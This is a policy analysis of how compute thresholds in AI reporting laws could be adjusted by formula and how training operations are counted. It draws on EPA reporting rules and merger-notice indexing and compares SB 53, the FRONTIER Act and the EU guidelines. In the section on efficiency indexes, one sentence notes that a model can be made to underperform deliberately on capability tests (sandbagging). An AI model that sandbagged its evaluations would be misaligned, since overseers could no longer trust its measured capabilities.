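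In December 2006, EPA let more facilities file a short form, on which they certify that their waste is under a limit without reporting quantities. It raised that limit for most chemicals from 500 pounds a year to 5,000, of which no more than 2,000 could be releases into the environment. EPA wanted to reduce paperwork, and it expected detailed reports to still cover about 99 percent of releases by weight nationwide.

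That was easily a substantial majority, but the figure did not reflect how much information local residents would lose. GAO calculated in 2007 that the change could remove the quantities from more than 22,000 of nearly 90,000 reports. A release that is trivial in the national total may be the largest in its town, and people living nearby are among the main users of the inventory. The change saved all facilities together about $6 million a year. A group of states sued EPA over the rule, and in March 2009 Congress canceled it and restored the old limit through a short provision in a spending act.

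Congress took over two years to reverse a rule that many of its members had opposed from the start, and it did so after an election had changed the balance of power. The episode is still better evidence for legislative control than the MTOPS record, where Congress never used its chance to stop an increase. Local residents and state governments had used the reports for nearly 20 years and noticed what they were losing. The public part of an AI reporting law might gain similar defenders, but few people outside the government would miss reports that only the government received.

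A similar test for AI could require any higher threshold to keep covering a substantial majority of the models that reach a given score on tests of dangerous capabilities. This would fit the purpose better than measuring coverage by total training compute, which would repeat EPA's mistake, because a few enormous runs could make up most of the total while many capable models went unreported. To calculate the share of models covered, the agency would need to know about models below its threshold, and could learn about them only from public information, voluntary tests or a lighter reporting duty that started lower.

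The 2006 rule also did not change the basic thresholds of 25,000 and 10,000 pounds. EPA reduced the information it received by changing who could use the short form. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have similar choices that section 3(f) does not restrict. For example, regulations would define the "substantial modification" after which a developer must publish a new report on a model. A broad definition would add work for companies unaffected by any change in the compute threshold, while a narrow one would let a developer keep improving a model for years without reporting on it again.

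## Automatic adjustment by formula

A legislature can keep a threshold up to date without giving an agency any discretion over it by writing a formula into the act that ties the number to a published statistic and changes it on a set date. This is called indexing. The SEC's wealth test for qualified clients is adjusted this way every five years.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 is a closer model for an AI reporting law. It requires companies to notify the government before large mergers, and a formula adjusts its main threshold every year. The AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU have no such formula.

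### Merger notices

Both companies in a merger above the threshold file a notice with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing the deal. Officials who see a possible threat to competition can demand more documents (a "second request") and go to court to stop the merger. The dollar threshold is only a first filter, like the compute threshold in a reporting law.

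According to notes in the U.S. Code, the act originally applied only if one company had at least $100 million in sales or assets and the other had at least $10 million. The purchase also had to leave the buyer with at least 15 percent of the other company, or more than $15 million of its shares and assets.

Those figures stayed the same for 24 years. Gross national product (GNP), the value of what a country's residents and companies produce in a year, rose from $1.9 trillion in 1976 to $10.3 trillion in 2000, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Gross National Product (GNP); Total, Transactions* (2026). Relative to the economy, a $15 million deal in 2000 was less than a fifth as large as it had been in 1976.

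Companies reported 1,589 transactions in fiscal year 1992 and a record 4,926 in fiscal year 2000, according to the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice (2002). The outdated threshold explains only part of this increase, because GNP grew by 57 percent over those eight years. Much of the rest must have come from a merger boom.

In December 2000, Congress raised the $15 million figure to $50 million and dropped the 15 percent test. A threshold that had kept pace with GNP since 1976 would have been about $82 million, so Congress made up only part of the lost ground. But it also provided for yearly adjustments, starting in fiscal year 2005:

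threshold = $50 million × GNP in the latest fiscal year ÷ GNP in the year to September 2003

GNP was $11.332 trillion in the base year and $30.375 trillion in the year to September 2025, so the threshold for 2026 should be:

$50 million × 30.375 ÷ 11.332 ≈ $134.0 million

The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) gives the official figure as $133.9 million. The notice doesn't include the calculation, and the small difference probably comes from revisions to GNP. For example, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross National Product (GNP)* (2025) put GNP in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of $31.116 trillion, and the bureau has since raised that estimate by 0.09 percent.

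The FTC only does this arithmetic and publishes the result. Its notice appeared on January 16, 2026, with no proposal or comment period, and took effect on February 17. Outsiders can do the same calculation in advance. The November figures in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross National Product (GNP)* (2026) imply a 2027 threshold of about $142 million, weeks before the FTC is due to announce it.

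The threshold can also fall. It tends to rise every year except in recessions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026). GNP fell by 2.4 percent in the year to September 2009, and the threshold fell the next year.

Congress tied the fees that companies pay with their notices to a different index, consumer prices. The FTC rounds the fees to the nearest $5,000 and doesn't change them if prices have risen by less than 1 percent. If the $50 million threshold had also followed consumer prices, it would now be a little under $90 million. Congress made the important decision when it chose the index, and the FTC has no discretion in applying the formula.

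### Filings after the increase

| Fiscal year | Transactions reported | Second requests | Share with a second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4,926 | 98 | 2.1% |
| 2001 | 2,376 | 70 | 3.1% |
| 2002 | 1,187 | 49 | 4.3% |
| 2003 | 1,014 | 35 | 3.6% |

Reported transactions fell by 79 percent in three years. The Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2003* (2004) attributes the fall "to a considerable extent" to the new law. But the agencies' *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2002* also mentions a decline in mergers.

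The value of the reported deals suggests that this decline was large. Their total value fell from about $3 trillion in 2000 to $407 billion in 2003. The newly exempt deals can't explain much of that drop, because even if all 4,926 transactions in 2000 had been worth $50 million each, they would have totaled less than $250 billion.

The share of deals that drew a second request doubled between 2000 and 2002, so the higher threshold seems to have exempted mainly deals that officials would have cleared anyway. But it also exempted others. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared newly exempt deals with others before and after the change. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes nearly all of that rise to companies responding to the lack of scrutiny.

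Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objects that Wollmann's data can't show whether the extra mergers harmed competition. The objection is fair, and Wollmann concedes it, but the fall in investigations matters more for a reporting law. The exempt mergers were still illegal if they harmed competition, but officials almost stopped investigating them once companies no longer had to report them. A government that raised a compute threshold would probably give similarly little attention to the models it had exempted.

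Wollmann studied a single 3.3-fold increase in the threshold. The yearly adjustments since then have been far smaller, including a 5.9 percent increase in 2026. A compute threshold that followed the largest training runs would have to rise at least fourfold every year, so each routine adjustment would be larger than the increase Wollmann studied.

Indexing has not kept the number of filings constant either. The Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *FY 2025 HSR Annual Report* counts 2,006 transactions, about twice as many as in 2003. The formula adjusts the threshold for economic growth but not for changes in how often companies merge.

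### Whether compute can support a similar formula

The merger formula works largely because GNP is an official statistic that no merging company can noticeably change. The government publishes it regularly and uses it for many other purposes. In 2025 a government shutdown delayed the third-quarter figure until December 23, but the FTC still published its new thresholds in mid-January.

No official statistic measures training compute. Epoch AI's list of large models is the nearest substitute, but many of its figures are rough estimates. If a statute used the list, a private institute's estimates would determine who has legal duties. That would invite a constitutional challenge, and the institute could change its methods or run out of money. A government office could produce better figures if the law required developers to report their training compute.

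A formula can adjust a compute threshold without agency discretion only if the law defines the formula's inputs precisely. If the formula uses "the largest training run", for example, the law must specify whether that includes an abandoned run, a military model or one trained in China. If the agency decides such questions each year, it regains much of the discretion that the formula was supposed to remove.

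An act can easily set a date for the adjustment, but large yearly increases would give developers a reason to delay finishing their models. If a compute threshold quadrupled every January, a developer whose model was at twice the threshold in November could escape the law by finishing it two months later. This is hardly a problem in merger law. The FTC's new threshold applies to deals that close on or after its effective date, but few companies would delay a merger to benefit from a 6 percent increase. The act could keep developers from waiting by applying the threshold in force when training began. It could also spread the increase over the year, at about 41 percent a quarter or 12 percent a month.

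It is also clear that merger thresholds should rise as the economy grows, because a $50 million deal matters less in a larger economy. Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. Each formula below rests on an assumption about what that purpose should be, and the formula itself cannot justify that assumption.

### Five candidate formulas

| Formula | Input | Who could publish it | Main weakness |
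|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly multiplier | None after the act passes | The legislature, in the act | Growth may slow down |
| Fraction of the largest known run | Compute used in that run | An agency, from developers' reports | One company can change the threshold for everyone |
| Top few developers | Ranking of developers by compute | An agency, from developers' reports | Companies can't tell in advance whether the law covers them |
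| Efficiency index | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nobody agrees on how to measure it |
| Dollar cost of training | Price of computing | An agency, from cloud prices | Companies that own their chips have no market price |

The simplest formula is a fixed multiplier, because it needs no data. For example, the act might quadruple the threshold every January. Companies could not manipulate the multiplier after the act passed, but the legislature would be relying on a forecast that could be wrong. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how such forecasts have changed. A 2018 analysis found that training compute could keep growing at its then-current rate until sometime between 2022 and 2028 at most. Researchers repeated the analysis in 2022 with more data and moved the range to between 2030 and 2040.

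Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 operations and quadruples every year, and the largest runs now use 10^27, Sacks's figure for the leading models. If developers stopped increasing their budgets, training runs would grow only as fast as chips improved, at about 49 percent a year. After three years the largest runs would use 3.3 × 10^27 operations, but the threshold would be 6.4 × 10^27, so the law would cover no developer.

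A multiplier can also raise the threshold above the compute used by the best models, even while the largest models keep growing. A threshold that started at GPT-4's level and quadrupled every year would have risen 32-fold in two and a half years, while most of the best models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

A threshold tied to the largest training run does not rely on a forecast. Heim and Koessler mention two versions, one equal to the compute of the highest-compute model and the other a tenth of that. Only a model that set a new compute record would cross the first. The second is more useful, and Kumar and Manning forecast that a similar test would cover a fairly steady number of new models each year.

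The threshold would depend heavily on what is known about the largest run. Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's public record, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which gives a threshold of 5 × 10^25. Sacks's figure gives a threshold of 10^26. The public record has hardly changed since mid-2025, so a threshold based on it would have stayed about the same while actual runs probably grew.

One company could also raise the threshold for everyone. A run of 10^28 operations would now cost about $3 billion, according to Clark's 2024 estimate adjusted for better chips. A company would not spend that much just to exempt its competitors, but it might do the run for its own reasons, and this would exempt every model below 10^27 operations, including its own smaller ones. Overstating the compute used in a run would be cheaper, and officials who expect companies to understate it might not check. Basing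 the threshold on the third-largest run, or on the median of the top five, would make it harder for one company to raise the threshold in either way.

Tying the threshold to the largest training run could also disclose confidential information. If the law sets the threshold at a tenth of that run, competitors can multiply it by ten to learn how much compute the leading developer used. By contrast, merger notices are exempt from public disclosure, and adjusting the merger threshold by GNP doesn't disclose any one company's data. The agency could round the compute threshold or again use a median.

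A law could instead cover a fixed number of developers, such as the five that used the most training compute in the past year. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, and it fits duties that apply once per company, such as publishing a safety plan. However, a company starting a training run could not know whether the law would cover it, because that would depend on its rivals' secret plans. The sixth-largest developer would be exempt even if its model were nearly as capable as the fifth's. The agency would need reports from developers outside the top five to rank them, and rules to stop a company from dividing its compute among subsidiaries. The merger statute deals with a similar problem by adding up the holdings of affiliated companies.

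Of the five, only an efficiency index would lower the threshold. It relies on effective compute, the compute a developer would have needed to match a model's performance without any improvement in algorithms since the base year. If efficiency has tripled since then, a run of 10^26 operations counts as 3 × 10^26, which has the same effect as dividing the threshold by three.

Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. Researchers don't agree on which measure of performance to use. Prediction error is fairly easy to measure but adds little to what training compute already indicates. Capability tests are more closely related to risk, but their scores can jump suddenly and depend on how the tester words the questions. Developers can also deliberately make a model underperform (sandbagging). Central estimates of efficiency gains range from threefold to twentyfold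 a year, and after three years those two rates would produce thresholds about 300 times apart.

Some of Heim and Koessler's objections apply less to an index for the whole industry. They point out that nobody can measure a particular model's effective compute before it exists, so a company could not use it to plan. If an agency published one rate for everyone each January, a company would know its threshold before it began training. Heim and Koessler also suggest that a good measure, based on a standard basket of tests, could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. However, statisticians took decades to develop reliable national accounts, and tests of AI become too easy within a few years.

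A dollar threshold also adjusts by formula, because a fixed sum buys more compute as chips improve. At the recent rate of improvement, a fixed cost figure such as SB 1047's floor is roughly equivalent to a compute threshold that rises by 49 percent a year.

The price of computing depends partly on who is buying it. Google designs its own chips instead of renting them, while other developers get discounts from cloud companies that have invested in them. SB 1047 dealt with this by using average cloud prices, but an average can change abruptly. The jump in performance per dollar after mid-2024 would have roughly doubled the equivalent compute threshold. A dollar threshold protects small companies well, but cheaper chips don't make a model less dangerous, so a law aimed at risk would need another justification for exempting models as chips get cheaper.

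### From 10^26 in 2026 to 2029

Each formula in the following table starts at 10^26 operations in 2026. The rising threshold quadruples every year, which is the low end of Epoch AI's range for growth in training compute. The falling threshold is divided by three every year to follow gains in algorithmic efficiency.

| Year | Rising fourfold a year | Fixed dollar cost | Falling threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
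| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2029 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

By 2029 the rising threshold is about 1,700 times as high as the falling one:

(4 × 3)^3 = 12^3 = 1,728

If chips keep improving at 49 percent a year from Clark's 2024 estimate, a training run at the rising threshold would cost about $600 million in 2029. A run at the falling threshold would cost about $350,000, which a university department or a small startup could afford. Both formulas would provide "automatic updates for technical progress," but the rising threshold would cover a handful of the world's richest companies, while the falling one would cover perhaps hundreds of organizations.

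The choice of index is therefore the main policy decision, and a legislature can't avoid it by asking for a neutral technical adjustment. If it compromised by applying both rates at once, the threshold would rise by a third each year and reach about 2.4 × 10^26 in 2029. That is close to leaving the threshold unchanged, and it would track neither the largest models nor a constant capability. A legislature that cares about both would do better to write two thresholds, each with its own formula and duties, much as Congress used separate indexes for merger thresholds and fees.

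### A formula as the default

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should be able to change even a threshold that adjusts automatically, because a formula can't reflect new evidence about which models are dangerous. The formula would then apply by default until an agency or the legislature replaced it.

With a default formula, a threshold keeps adjusting even when officials do nothing. Treasury's $10,000 figure, for example, would have kept changing during the five decades officials neglected it. But neglect is more dangerous if the formula is wrong, and a compute formula can go wrong quickly. A threshold that quadruples every year would rise 64-fold if nobody reviewed it for three years, perhaps above the compute used to train any existing model.

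The act could guard against this by capping the threshold, for example at a tenth of the largest run any developer has reported. In the earlier example, where budgets stopped growing, the threshold would have reached only 3.3 × 10^26 by 2029 instead of 6.4 × 10^27, and the largest models would still have exceeded it. The cap requires data on the largest run, which a reporting law can collect. The formula could also expire after three years, which would keep the threshold at its current level until the legislature renewed the formula.

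An agency power to pause an automatic increase would be easier to accept than a power to lower the threshold, because a pause could not extend the law to models already below the line. It would also reverse the default in the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold stays the same unless the Under Secretary raises it. Officials worried about smaller models would have to act before the next increase, or developers would get relief. If the formula lowered the threshold instead, inaction would bring more companies under the law, so a cautious legislature might require its own approval for each decrease.

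In merger law, a formula adjusts the dollar threshold. The FTC can't change the threshold, but with the Justice Department's agreement it can issue rules exempting classes of deals that are "not likely to violate the antitrust laws." Before 2001 it used this power to exempt many small purchases that met only the 15 percent test. Congress can still change any part of the system, as it did with the fees in December 2022. An AI law could likewise set the compute threshold by formula and let an agency exempt kinds of models that tests had shown to be harmless.

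Drafters of AI laws might also want to avoid the merger statute's phrase "as so adjusted and published," which suggests that a new threshold takes effect only if the FTC publishes it. The phrase has caused no trouble with mergers, but an administration that opposed an AI law's next adjustment might decline to publish it. With a fixed multiplier, the law could list the threshold for each year, and a company planning a 2028 training run could look it up in the statute.

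## The rules for counting operations

A company that knows the 2028 threshold in a statute may still not know whether the law will cover its model, because that also depends on which operations count. Besides the main training run, a developer may use compute for reinforcement learning, for other models that generate training data, and for failed runs. Changing the counting rule changes which models the law covers, even if the threshold stays at 10^26 operations.

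The project below is invented, but its proportions are plausible.

| Work | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating private training data | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Failed and abandoned runs | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^26 |
| Training a larger model to learn from | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.65 × 10^26 |

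The broadest count is almost four times the narrowest, so for this developer, switching from the narrowest to the broadest would have the same effect as cutting the threshold from 10^26 to about 2.6 × 10^25.

### What the current texts count

SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act copies this clause but changes the last item to "other substantial modification." Neither text mentions synthetic data, distillation, failed runs or merged models. Both say the total "includes" the listed items, so other items might count too.

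The FRONTIER Act's one-word change causes a problem because the bill defines "substantial modification" elsewhere for a different purpose. There it means a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's weights, which takes no training compute. The definition also applies only to frontier models, so it can't be used to decide whether a model is a frontier model. The Under Secretary must write criteria for the term within 180 days. A court probably wouldn't let those criteria extend the law to smaller models, but a developer just above the threshold could use narrow criteria to argue that its last round of fine-tuning wasn't substantial and shouldn't count. Using a different word in the counting clause would avoid this problem.

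The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and its preamble mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exclusions that "may change as technology evolves." This rule is close to the "inclusionary-by-default" approach that Erben and colleagues recommended. Although the guidelines do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

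The Commission does not seem to have revised the guidelines since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them July 18, 2026 in one place and April 28, 2026 in another, but describes the same main criterion as the 2025 version. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), gives the publication date as July 18, 2025, so the law firm most likely has the year wrong.

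The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, proposes principles for measuring training compute. Several exclude some computation and so reduce the total, which suits the companies that would have to report it, but the Commission adopted some of the same exclusions.

| Item | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | EU guidelines | Frontier Model Forum |
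|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted, but not the training of reward models | No separate rule |
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counted if private | Not mentioned |
| Training a "teacher" model | Not mentioned | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Failed runs | Not mentioned | Failed experiments not counted | Discarded versions not counted |
| Merged models | Not mentioned | All merged parts counted | Counted if trained further together |
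| Number formats | Integer and floating-point | All precisions equal | All formats equal |
| Repeated calculations to save memory | Not mentioned | Not counted | Not counted |
| Answering users | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it towards the answers that score well. A fairly small amount can decide whether the law applies. The model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens needed 9.6 × 10^25 operations for its main run. If its developer adds 5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, the total is:

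9.6 × 10^25 + 0.5 × 10^25 = 1.01 × 10^26 operations

The model exceeds the compute threshold under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, although the added operations equal only about 5 percent of those in the main run.

The model might not cross the threshold if the law counted only the operations that directly change it. Suppose the model writes ten answers for each one it learns from. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes about six, so 20 of every 26 operations go into writing. Only about 1.2 × 10^24 of the 5 × 10^24 operations then change the model's parameters, and the total falls to 9.7 × 10^25. The EU guidelines count only operations that directly change the model when deciding whether it is general-purpose, but count all operations that contribute when deciding whether it has systemic risk. The US wording, "computing for" reinforcement learning,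 seems to include the writing, but a developer in this position would have a strong reason to argue otherwise.

The answers also have to be graded, often by a separate reward model. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train that model and do not mention the compute used to run it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* treats this as a significant gap. It notes that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

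In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They based this figure on scaling-law data from 2022, in which a model's prediction error varied by about 1 percent from chance alone. The smallest improvement they could detect with confidence was therefore 2 percent, which took 14.4 percent more compute. They wanted to spare people who make small changes to existing models, including those behind more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

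Their rule would ignore the 5 × 10^24 operations in the example above, so the threshold would not cover the model. This is a poor result because reinforcement learning can achieve far more per operation than the 2022 data suggest. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's o1 used less than 10 percent as much compute for reasoning training as its likely base model, GPT-4o, used for pretraining. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer, but a 15 percent cutoff would still have excluded the training that made the gain possible. The cutoff makes more sense for those who modify someone else's model than for the company that built it.

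### Training data written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data written by other models. Epoch AI reports that generating such data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though it calls this a relatively extreme case. President Biden's 2023 executive order did not count the compute used to generate synthetic data toward its threshold.

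The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet. The exemption is practical, but a developer slightly above the threshold could drop below it by publishing its synthetic data. Few developers would want to give competitors that data, so the loophole is probably small.

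Discarded samples count, but a failed experiment in generating data doesn't, and the two are hard to tell apart. A developer that rejects 90 samples out of 100 has to count all 100, but one that rejects the whole batch can call the experiment a failure and count none. If the developer bought the data from another company, it may also not know how large the model that generated it was.

Newer uses of models fit the rules even less well. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to create practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading instructions. Other developers use models to filter or rewrite existing text. This compute appears to count under the guidelines' general rule, but none of the guidelines' examples settles the question.

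### Learning from a larger model

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run it to produce output, and to train the student on that output. The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher and always count the compute used to train the student. If the teacher's output is text, they would probably treat it as private synthetic data and count the compute used to produce it, but they don't cover the case where the student learns from the teacher's internal probabilities instead.

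Excluding the teacher's training makes sense because one teacher can produce many students. If each student's count included the teacher's total, a tiny model for a phone could count as one of the largest in the world. But the exclusion also lets a very capable student stay below the threshold. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company could train a teacher above the EU threshold, never offer it in Europe, and sell only the student there.

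As a remedy, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could either cover every distilled model whose teacher model was above the threshold or apply a threshold about a tenth as high to distilled models. In the United States, that lower threshold would be 10^25 operations. The evidence for the tenfold figure is weak, because it is the top of a range drawn from mostly small or old models. In one comparison they reproduce, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute for the same performance, a factor of only 2.5. They acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure these savings.

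The FRONTIER Act would deal with part of the problem. Under the bill, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model. A company that trains its own large teacher model would usually be covered, though not every duty would apply to the student model. The gap is larger when a different company makes the student from the teacher's output.

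### Failed runs

SB 53 counts "the original training run" but doesn't specify how to count operations if the run crashes and the developer restarts it from an earlier point. Clark allowed 50 percent extra for bugs and failed runs in his 2024 cost estimate. With that allowance, a successful run of 7 × 10^25 operations would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26.

The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions because the final model contains no information from them. The EU guidelines exclude research that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans," such as failed experiments and exploratory work. Both exclusions are sensible for wasted compute, because a law that counted it would penalize developers for inefficiency that doesn't make their models more dangerous.

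Neither rule deals well with a developer who trains several versions of a model and releases only the best. If there are ten versions, the Commission's reasoning about the 100 samples implies that all ten should count, since the developer needed them to find the best one, while the forum would count only one. Under the guidelines, the answer might depend on whether a person or a program compared the versions, which seems a strange basis for a legal duty.

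### Merged and modified models

Developers can combine the weights of two trained models, sometimes with better results than either gives alone. Under the EU guidelines, the combined model's training compute is the sum of the two, so merging two models of 6 × 10^25 operations each produces one of 1.2 × 10^26. The forum adds the compute together only if the developer trains the combined model further. It treats models that work together without being merged, such as a chatbot and a safety filter, as separate models. Harned describes a system of six openly available models that outperformed GPT-4o on one test, although each had used less than 10^26 operations. None of the current texts clearly requires anyone to add together the compute of all six.

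A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and continuing the training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. They propose a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations for such models in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. The EU guidelines count both the original training and the later training but don't adjust for the saving.

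It is also unclear which operations count when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a startup fine-tunes an openly released model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If the original run counts towards the startup's total, a few hours of fine-tuning would make it a frontier developer. If only the modifying company's compute counts, a well-funded company could add 9 × 10^25 operations to someone else's model and stay outside the law. SB 53's wording supports either reading, though its heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

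Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't know or estimate the original training compute, it uses fixed fallback thresholds. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that few modifications are likely to be that large. The original provider has to keep counting its own later training for as long as the model is in use, so a model can cross the threshold after release.

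### Estimating the total from hardware

The 6 × parameters × tokens formula gives a quick estimate for ordinary language models. A developer can also work from its hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Utilization, the share of peak speed that chips achieve, is always well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At full speed, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second would perform 3.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

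At 40 percent utilization: 3.9 × 10^26 × 0.40 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

At 25 percent utilization: 3.9 × 10^26 × 0.25 ≈ 9.7 × 10^25

The same cluster is therefore well above the threshold at 40 percent utilization and just below it at 25 percent. Outsiders can often estimate the number of chips and the length of the run, but they can rarely see utilization. The Commission also had to assume a figure, 50 percent, when it estimated the compute used to train one image model. That put the model just above 10^23 operations, the level at which the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose. At 45 percent, the model would have been below that level.

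Hardware estimates can also include operations that the rules exclude. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If they repeat the whole first pass, each parameter takes eight operations per token instead of six. If a cluster performed 1.3 × 10^26 operations this way, only 9.75 × 10^25 would count under the EU's and the forum's rules. Excluding the repeated operations is reasonable because they don't improve the model, but SB 53 doesn't mention them.

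The count also depends on how the rules treat number formats. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. The EU guidelines and the forum count both equally, so a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can finish sooner but can't reduce its total. The export metric that replaced MTOPS counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or longer, so it would exclude almost all the operations in most AI training. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, whereas the US texts include integer ones. A developer that found a way to train mainly with integers could argue that the EU threshold didn't apply.

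Under the guidelines, providers can use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. They are also asked to give the estimate to two significant figures, which is more precision than that margin supports. With a 30 percent margin, a reported total of 9.6 × 10^25 could mean anything from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, a range that includes the US threshold. The forum would allow simplifications that change the total by less than 5 percent, and even that could hide a crossing in this case. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set no margin, so a developer close to the threshold must decide how careful to be. A regulator could ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate if they differ. Erben and colleagues include this check among their options for verifying compute.

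### Compute used when the model runs

None of these texts counts the compute a model uses to answer its users. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually high compute per answer into an equivalent amount of training compute. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer can replace about 99 percent of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations that used 1,000 times the normal compute per answer would therefore count as a 10^26 model.

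Counting inference compute toward a threshold would be hard to put into a statute. The amount of training compute it can replace differs between tasks, and Pistillo and Villalobos give much higher figures for mathematics and coding. A developer also can't know before training how much compute its customers will use for each answer, which removes one of the main advantages of a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos expect enforcement to be difficult, but they think the cost of compute-heavy answers may discourage developers from relying on inference to stay under the threshold.

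The boundary between use and training is also unclear. If a company trains its next model on answers that its current model gave to paying customers, the EU guidelines, read literally, count the compute that produced those answers as compute used to generate private synthetic data. Customers' use of the current model would then push the next model towards the threshold.

### Fixing the number but delegating the count

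Congress could write a threshold of 10^26 operations into an act and let an agency write the counting rule. This looks like a sensible compromise, since legislators would decide roughly how large a model has to be for the act to apply, and specialists would decide how to treat reward models and repeated calculations. The techniques change too quickly for a legislature to follow. Erben and colleagues write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

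A statute that expressly lets an agency issue counting rules would also be better than one that doesn't address the question. California's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition but can't issue a counting rule, so developers there interpret the counting clause first, and a court may correct them years later. New York's new office probably can issue a counting rule. Companies that prepare a single set of documents for both states might then follow New York's rule in California too.

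The drawback is that the agency could change who is covered without anyone voting on it. If it decided to count failed runs, the developer in the first table would come under the law, even if the act barred anyone from lowering the threshold. An agency that wanted to help developers could instead exclude synthetic data and reinforcement learning answers. This concern is realistic, because EPA's 2006 change to its short form reduced the information that factories reported without changing the basic thresholds.

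The Commission has already shown how easily it can change a compute threshold through guidance. Its draft guidelines treated a model as general-purpose from 10^22 operations, and the final version raised this to 10^23, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. The Commission had decided that its smaller examples were academic research models that the act wasn't really meant to cover. That is a good reason, and the public had a month to comment on the draft. But the threshold rose tenfold in less than three months, and Parliament and the Council had no right to block the change, whereas they can block a delegated act. The Commission could revise its list of what counts towards 10^25 in the same way.

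### How a statute could limit the counting rule

Congress could list the main items in the act. The main training run, the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (including the answers written for it) and private synthetic data would always count. Safety testing, repeated calculations and answers to users would not count unless the developer trained on them. The agency would decide only about items the act doesn't list, guided by a stated principle such as the Commission's, that compute counts if it contributes to the model's capabilities.

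The act could also treat a large change in the count as a change in the threshold. Before adopting a new counting rule, the agency would recalculate the totals of the models already reported to it. If the typical total moved by more than, say, 10 percent, the agency would have to meet the conditions for changing the threshold or ask Congress. Alternatively, the agency could adjust the threshold to match. If a new rule raised the typical total by 20 percent, a threshold of 10^26 would become 1.2 × 10^26, and coverage would stay about the same. Even an agency that can only raise the threshold could make that adjustment.

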